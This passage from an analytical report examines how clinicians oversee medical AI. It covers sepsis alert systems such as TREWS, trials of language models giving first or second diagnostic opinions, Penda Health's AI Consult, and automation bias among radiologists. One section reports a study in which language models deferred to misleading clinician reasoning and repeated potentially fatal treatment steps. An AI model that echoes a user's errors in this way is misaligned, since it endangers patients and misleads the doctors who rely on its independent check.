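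Duke's hospitals have tried to limit interruptions automatically. Their system sends a page when a patient's risk crosses a threshold, then silences further pages about that patient for six hours, according to the university's health innovation institute, DIHI. Each hospital works out its own response with its care teams. This approach needs no central nurses, but it is less uniform than Kaiser's and carries the same risk as silencing repeat sepsis alerts.

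Froedtert, a health system in Wisconsin, has used a central team much like Kaiser's. Slides published by Becker's Hospital Review describe intensive care doctors, nurses and other clinicians watching a deterioration score across the whole system. In the Netherlands, *The organization of virtual care centers* compares central and local teams that handle alerts from remotely monitored patients. One central team has a front office that removes non-medical alerts, such as problems installing an app, before they reach a nurse. At a centre where each hospital's own nurses handle alerts, one participant estimated that the nurses forward about 20% of them to a specialist. Remotely monitored patients at these centres are less acutely ill than Kaiser's patients, so the proportion may differ on a hospital ward.

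## Sepsis alerts that clinicians confirm or dismiss at Johns Hopkins

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) at Johns Hopkins sends sepsis alerts straight to the clinicians treating the patient, who are asked to record whether they agree. At Kaiser Permanente, by contrast, remote nurses decide which alerts reach the ward. TREWS started at one community hospital in 2017 and later ran in five hospitals, three community and two academic.

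The developers trained TREWS on five years of records from three hospitals. Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022) explain in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* that TREWS learned several patterns of sepsis because the condition varies so much between patients. It also allows for other illnesses that can resemble sepsis in the data, such as chronic kidney disease, in which a patient's creatinine may be high every day.

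### One alert, from warning to treatment

Suppose a 70-year-old woman arrives in the emergency department with a cough and a fever. Her risk score rises, but TREWS doesn't send an alert until there is a sign that an organ is failing, because clinicians told the developers they wanted to be able to check an alert against the patient in front of them. Two hours later, a blood test shows a creatinine of 2.4 mg/dL, about twice the upper end of normal, and the alert appears.

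The doctor opens the TREWS page in the EHR and sees the measurements the model used, with a star beside the most important ones. To choose which to star, the software replaces the values one at a time with the population average and recalculates the risk. If an average creatinine would cut this patient's risk from 60% to 35%, while an average temperature would cut it only to 55%, creatinine is more likely to get a star.

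The stars don't show the doctor how much each value changed the risk, or in which direction, so a star could mark a reassuring result. Two measurements that usually rise together can also hide each other's effect, because the risk stays high when only one is replaced.

For the five oversight questions, the answers are:

1. *Who sees the output?* The patient's nurses and doctors see the same page, which has sections for the nurse's assessment, the doctor's evaluation and treatment. What each person can do there depends on their role.
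2. *When do they see it?* They see it once there is a sign of organ failure, which may be before or after the doctor has begun to suspect sepsis.
3. *What must they do?* The doctor, or another clinician with the authority to prescribe, is asked to confirm sepsis, dismiss the alert or pause it until more information is available. They can then order treatment from the same page. The usual first steps are blood cultures, antibiotics and fluids.
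4. *What happens if nobody responds?* Henry and colleagues describe no automatic handover to a senior doctor or another team.
5. *What is recorded?* The system logs the evaluation and when the clinician entered it, so a hospital can count late and missing answers.

The pause button is sensible because the woman's doctor may want a chest X-ray before deciding. With only confirm and dismiss buttons, the doctor would have to guess or ignore the alert. But if nobody returns to a paused alert, the effect is the same as dismissing it, so a hospital should count these abandoned alerts separately.

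### Response time as a measure of oversight

Over two years, TREWS screened 469,419 encounters at the five hospitals and raised 31,591 alerts, about one for every 15 encounters. Henry and colleagues report how many alerts had received an evaluation after one hour, after three hours and in total, which gives this breakdown:

| First evaluation | Share of alerts | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
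| Within 1 hour | 53% | 16,700 |
| Between 1 and 3 hours | 20% | 6,300 |
| After 3 hours | 16% | 5,100 |
| Never | 11% | 3,500 |

An 89% response rate is very high. According to Henry and colleagues, most systems either get a response to between 6% and 45% of alerts or need dedicated staff to handle them. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, an October 2026 commentary, reports that in 2023 staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of alerts from Epic's sepsis model.

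Response time is useful because a hospital can measure it for every alert and compare wards, shifts and sites. If one hospital answers 80% of its alerts within three hours and another answers 50%, managers know which one to investigate. However, response time only measures when someone clicked, so it can't show how carefully they considered the alert. A doctor who dismisses an alert in two seconds gets a better time than one who first spends twenty minutes examining the patient, and one who treats the patient at once but fills in the page four hours later will look slow. To judge the quality of the answers, a hospital would also have to review a sample of charts, especially those of patients who turned out to have sepsis after a doctor dismissed the alert.

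Clinicians confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated, and these confirmed alerts made up about a third of all alerts. The 38% figure resembles a positive predictive value, but clinicians judged each case after seeing the alert, so an alert that persuades a doctor to call a borderline case sepsis counts as correct. The system's sensitivity was 82%, so it missed almost one in five sepsis cases.

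### The difference in deaths

Adams and colleagues (2022) studied whether patients did better when a clinician confirmed the alert promptly. TREWS monitored about 590,000 encounters during the study, and the main analysis covered 6,877 patients with sepsis whose alert came before they had received antibiotics. The researchers compared patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours with the rest, whose alerts clinicians had dismissed, confirmed later or never answered.

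After adjustment, the in-hospital death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower in the promptly confirmed group (95% interval 1.7 to 5.1). The relative reduction was 18.7% (9.4% to 27.0%), as *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, a 2026 review, also reports. The absolute and relative reductions together imply a death rate of about 14.3% with prompt confirmation and 17.6% without it. In the Hopkins research, prompt confirmation was also associated with earlier antibiotics, which are the most obvious way it could save lives.

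Later accounts often make the result sound stronger than it is. Bayesian Health, which sells the commercial successor to TREWS, rounds the relative figure down to 18% but presents it as cause and effect. Its press release in Health IT Outcomes, *Bayesian Health Receives First-Ever FDA Clearance For Continuous AI Sepsis Monitoring*, says patients are 18% less likely to die when clinicians act on its alerts in time. The October 2026 commentary calls the study a trial, although nobody assigned patients to a prompt or a slow response. Clinicians decided which alerts to answer, and they may have had reasons that also affected who survived.

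### What else could explain it

The researchers adjusted for how patients presented and how ill they were. They also excluded patients who were already on antibiotics when the alert came, which removes many cases that a doctor had recognised without the alert. These reasonable precautions make it less likely that patients whose alerts were promptly confirmed were simply healthier to begin with.

Adjustment can account only for what is in the record, though. An emergency doctor can often tell from across the room that a patient is seriously ill, and little of that impression becomes data. Suppose some sepsis cases are obvious in this way and others are not. Obvious cases have a 12% chance of dying and unclear ones 22%, perhaps because the unclear patients are frail or have another illness that hides the infection. Prompt confirmation makes no difference to anyone. If 77% of the promptly confirmed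 cases are obvious, compared with 44% of the rest, the death rates will be:

Prompt confirmation: 0.77 × 12% + 0.23 × 22% = 14.3%

No prompt confirmation: 0.44 × 12% + 0.56 × 22% = 17.6%

These made-up numbers reproduce the gap of 3.3 points without any benefit from the alert. The study could instead underestimate the benefit of a quick response if doctors respond fastest to the patients who look worst and those patients are more likely to die.

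Staffing is another possible cause. When one doctor covers two wards overnight, alerts go unanswered for hours, but so do calls from nurses and abnormal blood results, so patients on those wards might die more often even without TREWS. Doctors who answer alerts promptly may also be more careful in general. Some patients near the end of life don't want aggressive treatment, so their doctors have little reason to confirm an alert. Comparing each doctor's own cases, or the same ward on quiet and busy shifts, would help account for some of these differences.

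Better adjustment would also not show the effect of installing TREWS, because every patient in the comparison was in a hospital that used it. Even a perfect estimate would give only the effect of prompt confirmation. Some doctors who confirmed an alert within three hours would have recognised the sepsis just as quickly without it. Part of the gap could also come from harm in the other group, if dismissing an alert made doctors slower to reconsider sepsis later.

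Kaiser's evaluation counted every patient who reached the alert threshold, which avoided the problem of selecting patients by whether a clinician responded. A similar study of TREWS, ideally with hospitals starting to use it in a random order, would include the patients whose alerts nobody answered.

Randomised evidence on sepsis alerts is scarce. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a 2025 review of 11 studies of machine-learning tools, found only three that measured effects on care or patient outcomes. One was the TREWS study, and another was a cluster-randomised trial at a single centre in Thailand, which assigned groups of patients to an alert or to standard care. With the alert, 68% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60% without it. This suggests that alerts speed up treatment, but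 the trial tested a different tool from TREWS, and faster antibiotics do not guarantee fewer deaths.

A 2024 meta-analysis, *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, pooled 18 studies of various alert systems and found that the risk of death was 19% lower with an alert system (95% interval 9% to 29%). This is almost the same as the TREWS figure, but the meta-analysis examined whether a hospital had an alert system, while the TREWS study examined how clinicians responded to one.

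### Interviews with 20 clinicians

Henry and colleagues interviewed 13 doctors and 7 nurses at a 285-bed community hospital between October 2018 and April 2019. All had used TREWS for at least six months. The nurses used it in the emergency department or intensive care, and the doctors used it there or on general wards.

Most of the clinicians interviewed described TREWS as a helper. Several called it a "second pair of eyes" that drew their attention to a patient or a change they might have missed while busy. Emergency staff used it to decide whom to see next. The doctors considered themselves responsible for the diagnosis and said they would follow their own judgement if they disagreed with the alert. One said an alert might bring another diagnosis to mind, but the doctors distinguished this from being swayed. People don't always notice what has influenced them, so the interviews are better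 evidence of how clinicians saw their role than of how independent their decisions were.

Nobody fully understood how the model worked. Most could not explain how it differed from the older alert it had replaced, except that it used more measurements. TREWS had learned combinations of measurements from past patients, so a result within the normal range could still add to the estimated risk. Some thought it checked whether values had crossed fixed limits, as the older alert did.

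This did not bother the clinicians much. They did not think that knowing the model's reasoning in a particular case would change their decision, and few had time to study the starred measurements. They trusted the system because they had watched how it behaved with different kinds of patient, and because a colleague or head of department had recommended it. Some wanted to know whether the developers had tested it on patients like theirs, which is also the purpose of local validation. They also liked being able to question the designers and adjust the alert's sensitivity for their own department.

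The developers had made this easier by introducing the system slowly. They ran it only in the emergency department from November 2017 to March 2018, checked its connection to the EHR and made changes before extending it to the wards. They attended staff meetings throughout and added a button for questions. According to the October 2026 commentary, this kind of collaboration was probably a major reason for the system's success. The interviews support that view, but no hospital tried TREWS without such collaboration, so nobody knows how much it contributed.

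The clinicians also had concerns. One emergency doctor said the system "can't help you with what it can't see". Some feared that colleagues would stop assessing patients for themselves and lose the skill. Others worried that regulators might use such systems to enforce standard treatment, even when the doctor at the bedside disagreed. The clinicians said evidence from clinical trials could persuade them to act on an alert before a patient had symptoms, as could the experience of dismissing an alert and later finding that the patient had sepsis.

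Waiting for organ failure gives the doctor something to verify, which probably raised the response rate, but it also reduces the warning time that a prediction model is supposed to provide.

The interviews probably make TREWS look more popular than it would be elsewhere. The clinicians had volunteered to take part, the interviewers knew the system, and one of the paper's authors, Suchi Saria, founded Bayesian Health. The older alert had also set a low standard. One doctor complained that it kept prompting for another lactate test whenever anyone opened the chart, even after the doctor had recorded that the patient did not have sepsis.

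### The commercial version since 2025

By September 2025, Cleveland Clinic had installed Bayesian Health's software in 13 hospitals (Cleveland Clinic, 2025). In a pilot at Fairview Hospital covering more than 3,330 patients, the software produced one-tenth as many false alerts as older rule-based tools, identified 46% more sepsis cases and flagged seven times as many cases before patients received antibiotics. These are large improvements over a weak alternative. In its announcement, Cleveland Clinic gives no figures for deaths or length of stay in the pilot, and discloses that it has invested in the company.

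James Leo, physician leader at MemorialCare, another health system, puts the absolute reduction in mortality at 3.6 percentage points "when providers engage" with the alert, according to MedCity News' *How Bayesian Health's Sepsis AI Tool Is Decreasing Alerts & Saving Lives* (2026). Leo also says the time to antibiotics halves when they engage within the first hour. The mortality figure is close to the 3.3 points at Johns Hopkins, but it doesn't add much confidence because it appears to depend on the same comparison between patients whose clinicians responded and patients whose clinicians did not. If doctors at both systems respond faster to clearer cases, both will find a similar gap.

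The FDA (2026), the US medical device regulator, cleared the software in April 2026. The cleared version uses 115 items from the record and displays a flag reading "Sepsis Risk High" for patients who may have sepsis or develop it within 24 hours. Clinicians are not to rely on the flag alone. The software can work with any vendor's EHR, but each hospital has to connect the 115 inputs to the right local fields. The inputs include medications, procedures and requests for specialist advice, which can reflect a clinician's existing suspicion of sepsis. A hospital should therefore check how well the flag identifies sepsis before clinicians have acted on their own suspicions, as Kamran and colleagues did for Epic's model.

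The validation study covered 7,732 encounters at four hospitals. According to Innolitics' *Bayesian Health Sepsis Flagging Device*, the software flagged 79.4% of sepsis cases (95% interval 74.2% to 84.6%) and correctly left 89.5% of other encounters unflagged. The listed target was for the lower end of both intervals to exceed 80%. The result for encounters without sepsis easily met this target, and the FDA cleared the device although the result for sepsis cases fell short.

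The width of the first interval suggests that the study had roughly 230 sepsis cases, or 3% of encounters. If so, the software flagged about 180 of them, along with nearly 790 encounters without sepsis, which gives a PPV of about 19%. Clinicians at Johns Hopkins confirmed twice that share of alerts, 38%. The software has probably changed since then, and the PPV is based on a study definition of sepsis, while the 38% is based on clinicians' own answers. A hospital planning its staffing should use the 19% figure until it has tested the flag on its own patients.

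Hospitals now also have a financial reason to adopt the software. In September 2026, Bayesian Health (2026) announced that it had qualified for a Medicare add-on payment, which gives hospitals extra money for using certain new technologies.

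## Language models as a first or second opinion

Each alert at Kaiser Permanente and Johns Hopkins screens for one kind of emergency. A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, can suggest diagnoses and next steps for almost any patient. A hospital that offers one has to decide whether doctors see its opinion before or after forming their own. Doctors who see it first may consider diagnoses they would not otherwise have thought of, but it may also pull their own judgement towards it, an effect called anchoring. Doctors who commit to a view first can compare it with the model's, but may be reluctant to change their minds.

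### The 2024 trial

Interest in whether language models should give a first or second opinion grew out of a study in which GPT-4 did not clearly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians written descriptions of difficult cases. Some could use OpenAI's GPT-4 along with their usual references, and the others had only the references. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The adjusted difference was 2 percentage points (95% interval −4 to 8), which rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%, and it scored an estimated 16 points higher than the physicians who did not have it.

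The physicians hardly benefited from the program, even though it outscored them. They may have given it poor instructions, stuck to their first idea or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted that idea. *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review, points out that the trial tested none of these explanations. The trial did show that access to a good model was not enough, so researchers began to study how doctors use one.

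Access alone did seem to help in another trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, in which 92 physicians decided how to manage patients in five written cases. GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 points and added about two minutes per case, according to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*. The extra time may account for some of the gain.

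### The same cases with the AI first or second

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, reused the 2024 cases to compare two orders of work. They recruited 70 American physicians, 39 of them still in training and nearly all in internal medicine. Each had an hour to complete up to six cases. The researchers did not retrain GPT-4, but wrote a long prompt that made it follow a fixed procedure:

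1. The physician pastes in the case. In the clinician-first group, the physician has already answered it and pastes in those answers too.
2. The model gives five possible diagnoses, in order of likelihood, and seven next steps.
3. The model combines the two opinions in a table that shows who proposed each diagnosis, where they agree and what evidence supports or contradicts each one. In the AI-first group this table was optional.
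4. The physician can question the model before submitting a final answer.

| | Physicians | Cases | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual references only | 43 | 146 | 75% |
| Clinician first, then AI | 43 | 146 | 82% |
| AI first, then clinician | 27 | 108 | 85% |
| AI alone | none | 30 | 87% |

The first two rows show the same physicians before and after they saw the model's opinion, so some of their improvement could come from looking at the case again. They also knew they could revise their answers, but they don't seem to have made less effort on their first answers, since their 75% is close to the 74% on the same cases in 2024.

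Overall, the AI-first and clinician-first groups differed by 3 points (95% interval −1.7 to 7.6), but the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points. The AI-first group scored 8.9% higher (1.1% to 16%) on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient. This is weak evidence for showing the AI's opinion first, because it was one of several secondary comparisons and the clinician-first procedure often went wrong. Six physicians in the clinician-first group did not always follow the instructions, and the model left out the combined table in 10% of that group's cases.

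The cases also suited the model. When its advice is usually right, physicians who copy it will score about as well as those who weigh it carefully, so a high score could come from either.

The clinician-first order has the practical advantage of preserving the doctor's own answer. Everett and colleagues found that scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases after the physician read the model's opinion and fell in 8%. They could not make this comparison for the AI-first group, because there was no earlier answer to compare. A hospital that wants to know how often its AI leads doctors to abandon a correct diagnosis needs them to record a view before seeing the AI's opinion, at least in a sample of cases.

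Neither group did better than the AI alone. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pooled earlier studies and also found that clinicians with a model did not always outperform the model by itself. The gap was wider in *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which tested treatment plans. AI support raised the scores of 250 Chinese physicians by about 13 points out of 100, but the system's own plans scored 19 points above those of the physicians it had helped. These tests supply the facts in writing and reward complete answers, which favours the AI. They do not measure whether anyone would ask the right questions or notice how ill the patient looked.

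### A second opinion that has seen the first

The prompt in Everett and colleagues' trial told GPT-4 to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's answers. To check whether it did, the researchers compared its output in 29 cases where it had not seen the physician's answers with its output in 29 where it had. The model's list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses in 3% of cases when it had not seen the answers and 48% when it had. For next steps, complete overlap rose from 24% to 52%. These percentages are rough because the groups were small, but the difference in diagnoses is too large to be chance.

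Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, studied this effect in 21 versions of eight models, using 61 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each model first analysed a case alone, then received the same case with a clinician's reasoning attached and an instruction to do its own analysis. The reasoning was either expert and included the correct diagnosis, or misleading, omitting the correct diagnosis and including some potentially harmful next steps.

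The models included the correct diagnosis more often when given expert reasoning, by an average of 20.4 percentage points. Some of this gain is copying, since the answer was on the clinician's list. Misleading reasoning made them include it less often, by an average of 5.4 points, but the effect varied widely between models. GPT-4o lost 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro lost almost nothing. GPT-5 lost 10.4 points when it answered immediately, but between 1.7 and 4.4 at settings that let it reason for longer.

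The models also repeated dangerous advice. Clinicians had graded each harmful step by the worst injury it could cause. GPT-4o repeated 78% of the steps that could kill a patient, compared with 26% for GPT-5 and 11% for Gemini 3 Pro, both at their highest reasoning settings. These rates seem to count any step that a model repeated at least once in 20 runs, so the rate for a single answer would be lower.

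Doctors tend to treat a model's agreement as confirmation. Suppose a doctor is right for 70 of every 100 patients, and a model that has not seen the doctor's answers is right for about 80. Both are right for 56 patients and both are wrong for 6, including 2 for whom they make the same mistake. They agree on 58 patients, and the shared answer is correct for 56 of them, or 97%.

Now suppose the model is shown the doctor's answer and adopts it in half of the cases where they would have disagreed. They agree on 79 patients, but the shared answer is correct for only 63 of them, or 80%. The model disagrees with the doctor on 14 of the 30 patients the doctor got wrong, compared with 28 before. The doctor would have less reason to trust the model, even though it agrees more often.

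The simplest remedy is to send the model the case without the doctor's opinion, store its answer, and only then exchange the two opinions. Software can withhold the doctor's opinion more reliably than a prompt can make the model ignore it. Lopez and colleagues also tested two fixes for models that are given the doctor's opinion. Telling the model that the clinician was uncertain restored the lost accuracy in three recent models and kept the benefit of expert reasoning. The other fix was to run the model 20 times and keep only the steps that appeared in more than half of the runs. Across all the models, this cut the repetition of potentially fatal steps from 32.1% to 5.3%.

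Hiding the doctor's diagnosis would not make the model fully independent in a real hospital. The record still contains the questions the doctor asked and the tests the doctor ordered, which reveal what the doctor suspects. The first version of Epic's sepsis model had the same weakness because it used antibiotic orders as an input.

### Suggestions during the consultation

Some assistants offer suggestions while the doctor is still talking to the patient, so their advice comes neither clearly before nor clearly after the doctor's own view. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) tested an assistant that listened to the conversation and kept updating a list of possible diagnoses, questions to ask and examinations to perform. Thirteen family doctors in Madrid each held 20 spoken consultations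 with simulated patients. The doctors could see the assistant's screen in 140 of the 260 consultations, chosen at random.

Doctors could submit up to three diagnoses. Their list included the correct one in an adjusted 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it, a difference of 12.3 percentage points (95% interval 2.7 to 22.6). Their first choice was correct in 57.0% of consultations with the assistant and 47.8% without it, but that difference could be due to chance. The comparison favours the assistant because doctors in the other consultations could not look anything up. At least one of the researchers is affiliated with Medsys AI, the assistant's manufacturer.

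To look for over-reliance, the researchers generated the assistant's suggestions in every consultation but hid them in the unassisted ones. When the assistant was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched the wrong suggestion in 29 of 51 consultations (56.9%) where the doctor could see the assistant's screen, and in 19 of 47 (40.4%) where the screen was hidden. Doctors evidently make many of the same mistakes unprompted, so only the difference between these rates can count as over-reliance. After adjustment, the difference was 17 percentage points, with an interval from −2.7 to 36.8. Because the interval includes zero, the result suggests over-reliance but doesn't establish it, and a larger study could confirm the difference or find none.

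The assistant appeared to help doctors most on the hardest quarter of cases, where they improved by 44 points, and to make them slightly worse on the easiest quarter, where they dropped by 8 points. The researchers defined difficulty by how often unassisted doctors got each case right, which exaggerates both results. If unassisted doctors solved a case partly by luck, it will count as easy, and assisted doctors will seem to have done badly on it.

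### Penda Health's traffic lights

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year's internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to check what the clinical officer enters in the record, so the clinician always gives the first opinion.

Penda reached this design by trial and error. In the first version, described in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, clinicians had to press a button and choose a type of advice. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) report in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* that clinicians did so in only about 60% of visits. Penda then tried running the check automatically when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward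 to take back. The current version runs each time the clinician finishes a main field, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, and usually answers within three seconds.

| Colour | Meaning | What the clinician sees | What the clinician must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | No concern | A tick | Nothing |
| Yellow | Moderate concern | A bell that opens the advice | Nothing, though they can read it |
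| Red | Possible danger to the patient | A pop-up window | Read and acknowledge it before continuing |

After acknowledging a red alert, the clinician can leave the entry unchanged. One clinical officer, Njeri, credits AI Consult with helping her find a heart defect in an infant, according to Michigan Public (2026). She heard a whooshing sound through her stethoscope, and a specialist later confirmed the diagnosis. "That's something I would have missed on any other day," she said.

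Penda sets the threshold for each colour by giving the model written definitions and examples. In early tests, the model raised red alerts for gaps in the patient's history that were reasonable to point out but too common to fix, so Penda relaxed the rule. It also added the green tick because clinicians were waiting to see whether an alert would appear.

Managers track the share of visits that end with a red alert unresolved. At first this was 35% to 40%, whether or not clinicians could see the alerts. Penda then made the tool more reliable, coached its users and showed each of them how they ranked against colleagues. The share fell to about 20% for clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% for the others. Ranking clinicians this way puts pressure on them to agree with the tool, because a clinician who correctly rejects a red alert gets a worse score.

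### Errors as rated by doctors

In their 2025 study, Korom and colleagues randomly gave AI Consult to half of the clinicians at 15 clinics. They report 39,849 visits, although their two groups add up to 39,579. Independent physicians, who did not know which visits had used the tool, read the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits. In the main study period, they found 16% fewer diagnostic errors with AI Consult (95% interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%). The published figures imply that treatment errors occurred in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it.

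These ratings are a rough measure of care. When two physicians rated the same visit, they agreed on whether it contained an error only modestly more often than chance. They also worked from the notes, without seeing the patient. AI Consult prompts clinicians to write fuller notes, which can make the same care look better. OpenAI funded the study, selected the raters and took part in the analysis.

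Physicians still found treatment errors in 34% of visits whose last treatment check was green, compared with 68% of those whose last check was red. One reason may be that GPT-4o tends to go along with clinicians, but Lopez and colleagues observed this when they asked it for a diagnosis, not when they asked it to find faults, as Penda does.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised trial at all 16 clinics, with 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients. A panel of Kenyan family doctors reviewed 2,000 visits. With AI Consult, the odds of a better rating were 74% higher for the diagnosis and 71% higher for the treatment plan.

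The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. It judged 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel considered their decision about whether to follow it justified in only 28% of cases. Clinicians were free to ignore the tool, and the trial did not add incentives to use it, whereas the 2025 study used coaching and rankings.

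### What happened to patients

Neither study found a clear benefit for patients:

| Outcome | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 study: not feeling better after eight days | 4.3% | 3.8% |
| 2026 trial: treatment failure within 14 days | 2.0% | 2.2% |
| 2026 trial: death or hospital admission | 0.4% | 0.3% |

Only about 39% of patients in the 2025 study answered the follow-up call, so its figures are weak. The trial reached nearly all its patients and counted treatment as a failure if, for example, the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed emergency care or had received an inappropriate prescription.

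Treatment failure was slightly more common with AI Consult, but after adjustment for clinic and clinical officer the odds were 23% lower. Adjustment can reverse the direction because the mix of clinics differed between the groups, with one clinic supplying 23% of the patients in the AI group and 9% of the others. The 95% interval runs from 45% lower odds to 8% higher, so the tool may have had no effect. Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%. They estimate about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients. That reduction would be worth having for a tool that costs four cents a visit, but it is too small for this trial to confirm.

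The comparison may also have understated the effect. The trial began four days after the 2025 study ended, in many of the same clinics. Korom and colleagues found that clinicians with the tool learned to avoid red alerts, as the share of visits that started with a red alert fell from 45% to 35%. If some of those clinicians then joined the trial's control group, they would have brought that learning with them.

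The trial's reviewers attributed no serious harm to AI Consult, but the trial was too small to rule out rare harms. In the 2025 study, one patient in each group died in a case where the model had raised red alerts. The clinician in the group without the tool could not see the alerts. The patient who died in the group with the tool was an infant with low oxygen. That case came early in the study, when red alerts did not always appear on the screen, and Korom and colleagues could not tell whether the clinician had seen them.

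### What may not carry over to hospitals

Penda's patients mostly come with a recent complaint and see one clinician in a visit of 10 to 15 minutes. A hospital patient may stay for a week under several teams, whose notes contradict or repeat each other, so it would be less clear when the model should check the record and who should receive a red alert. Hospital doctors often write their notes after they have seen the patient and given orders. Penda had to coach its clinicians out of that habit because the model's advice came too late to use.

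All of Penda's clinics share one EHR and have much the same tests and medicines, but Penda still had to rewrite its prompts to stop the model from recommending tests the clinics did not have. A system with several hospitals would need to do this for each site. Its specialists may also make fewer of the errors that AI Consult catches in clinical officers' work, and its nurses and doctors already receive many other alerts. But deaths and other serious outcomes are more common in hospitals, so a trial there could measure benefit and harm with fewer patients. Kenya's medical device regulator decided that AI Consult was outside its remit, but regulators elsewhere might decide differently.

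The closest hospital evidence comes from a study in which the AI gave the first opinion. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot that interviewed outpatients at two Chinese hospitals and sent the specialist a report with likely diagnoses and suggested tests. The 111 specialists spent about 15 seconds on each report before seeing the patient. Consultations took 3.1 minutes on average with the chatbot and 4.4 without it.

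Tao and colleagues found no detectable difference between the notes specialists wrote with and without the chatbot's report, and they take this as evidence that doctors did not simply adopt its suggestions. That is less certain given that, of the 72 specialists who found the chatbot useful for decisions, 63 named its preliminary diagnoses as one of its most valuable features. More than a quarter of the notes the researchers compared with the chatbot's reports contained no diagnosis, so in those cases nobody can tell whether the report changed the doctor's mind.

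## What clinicians do when the AI is wrong

Most oversight designs described so far leave a clinician to accept or reject what the AI produces. That protects patients only if the clinician notices when the AI is wrong, and AHRQ warns that people are not always effective or consistent reviewers. Researchers have tested this by giving doctors wrong advice, and have also studied whether doctors who use AI get worse at working without it.

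### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating that helps doctors decide what to do next. The radiologists saw a suggested category for each mammogram. They believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen them. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

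| Experience | Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Radiologists who averaged more than 15 years of practice resisted wrong AI suggestions better than less experienced radiologists, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). They still gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the AI suggested the wrong one.

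The simulated AI was wrong in 30% of the 40 cases, which *Augmentation or erosion?* considers far above the error rate of systems in clinical use. This makes the total damage look larger than it would be in practice. An inexperienced reader's overall accuracy depends on the AI's error rate *e*:

overall accuracy = (1 − *e*) × 79.7% + *e* × 19.8%

If the AI's error rate were 30%, 62% of the reader's ratings would be correct. If it were 2%, 78.5% would be correct, so wrong advice would lead to only about one more incorrect rating in 80.

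That calculation assumes that radiologists would still rate 19.8% of the wrongly labelled mammograms correctly if errors were rare, which the experiment cannot show. Radiologists who see an error in every third or fourth case may become suspicious. If they saw one in every fifty, they might check less and miss more errors. On the other hand, their ratings in the experiment did not affect any patients, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work.

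The experiment also had no readings without AI, a limitation that Diagnostic Imaging reports. If radiologists working alone would have rated only half of those 12 mammograms correctly, then wrong advice lowered the inexperienced group's accuracy by 30 percentage points, not 60.

In an eye-tracking study by Taib and colleagues, ten breast-screening readers from England's NHS interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without AI and 39% with it. With AI, they also looked at those cancers less often and for less time, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. However, the readers were good at rejecting the AI's suggestions when it wrongly marked healthy tissue, as Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports.

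A likely reason for the difference is that one check takes more work than the other. A reader can check a mark by looking closely at one spot, but checking an unmarked image means searching all of it as if the AI were not there. The study was small and included more AI errors than a reader would see in a normal day's work, so the exact figures may not apply in a screening clinic.

This tendency to follow bad advice is neither new nor limited to AI. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease care, describes a study of automated readings of heart tracings. Clinicians accepted a wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes another experiment, in which physicians did about equally badly whether they thought the same wrong advice came from an AI or a human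 expert. One human reader could therefore mislead a second in much the same way.

### Physicians with AI training

One obvious remedy is to teach doctors how language models fail. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) studied 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on what the models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically.

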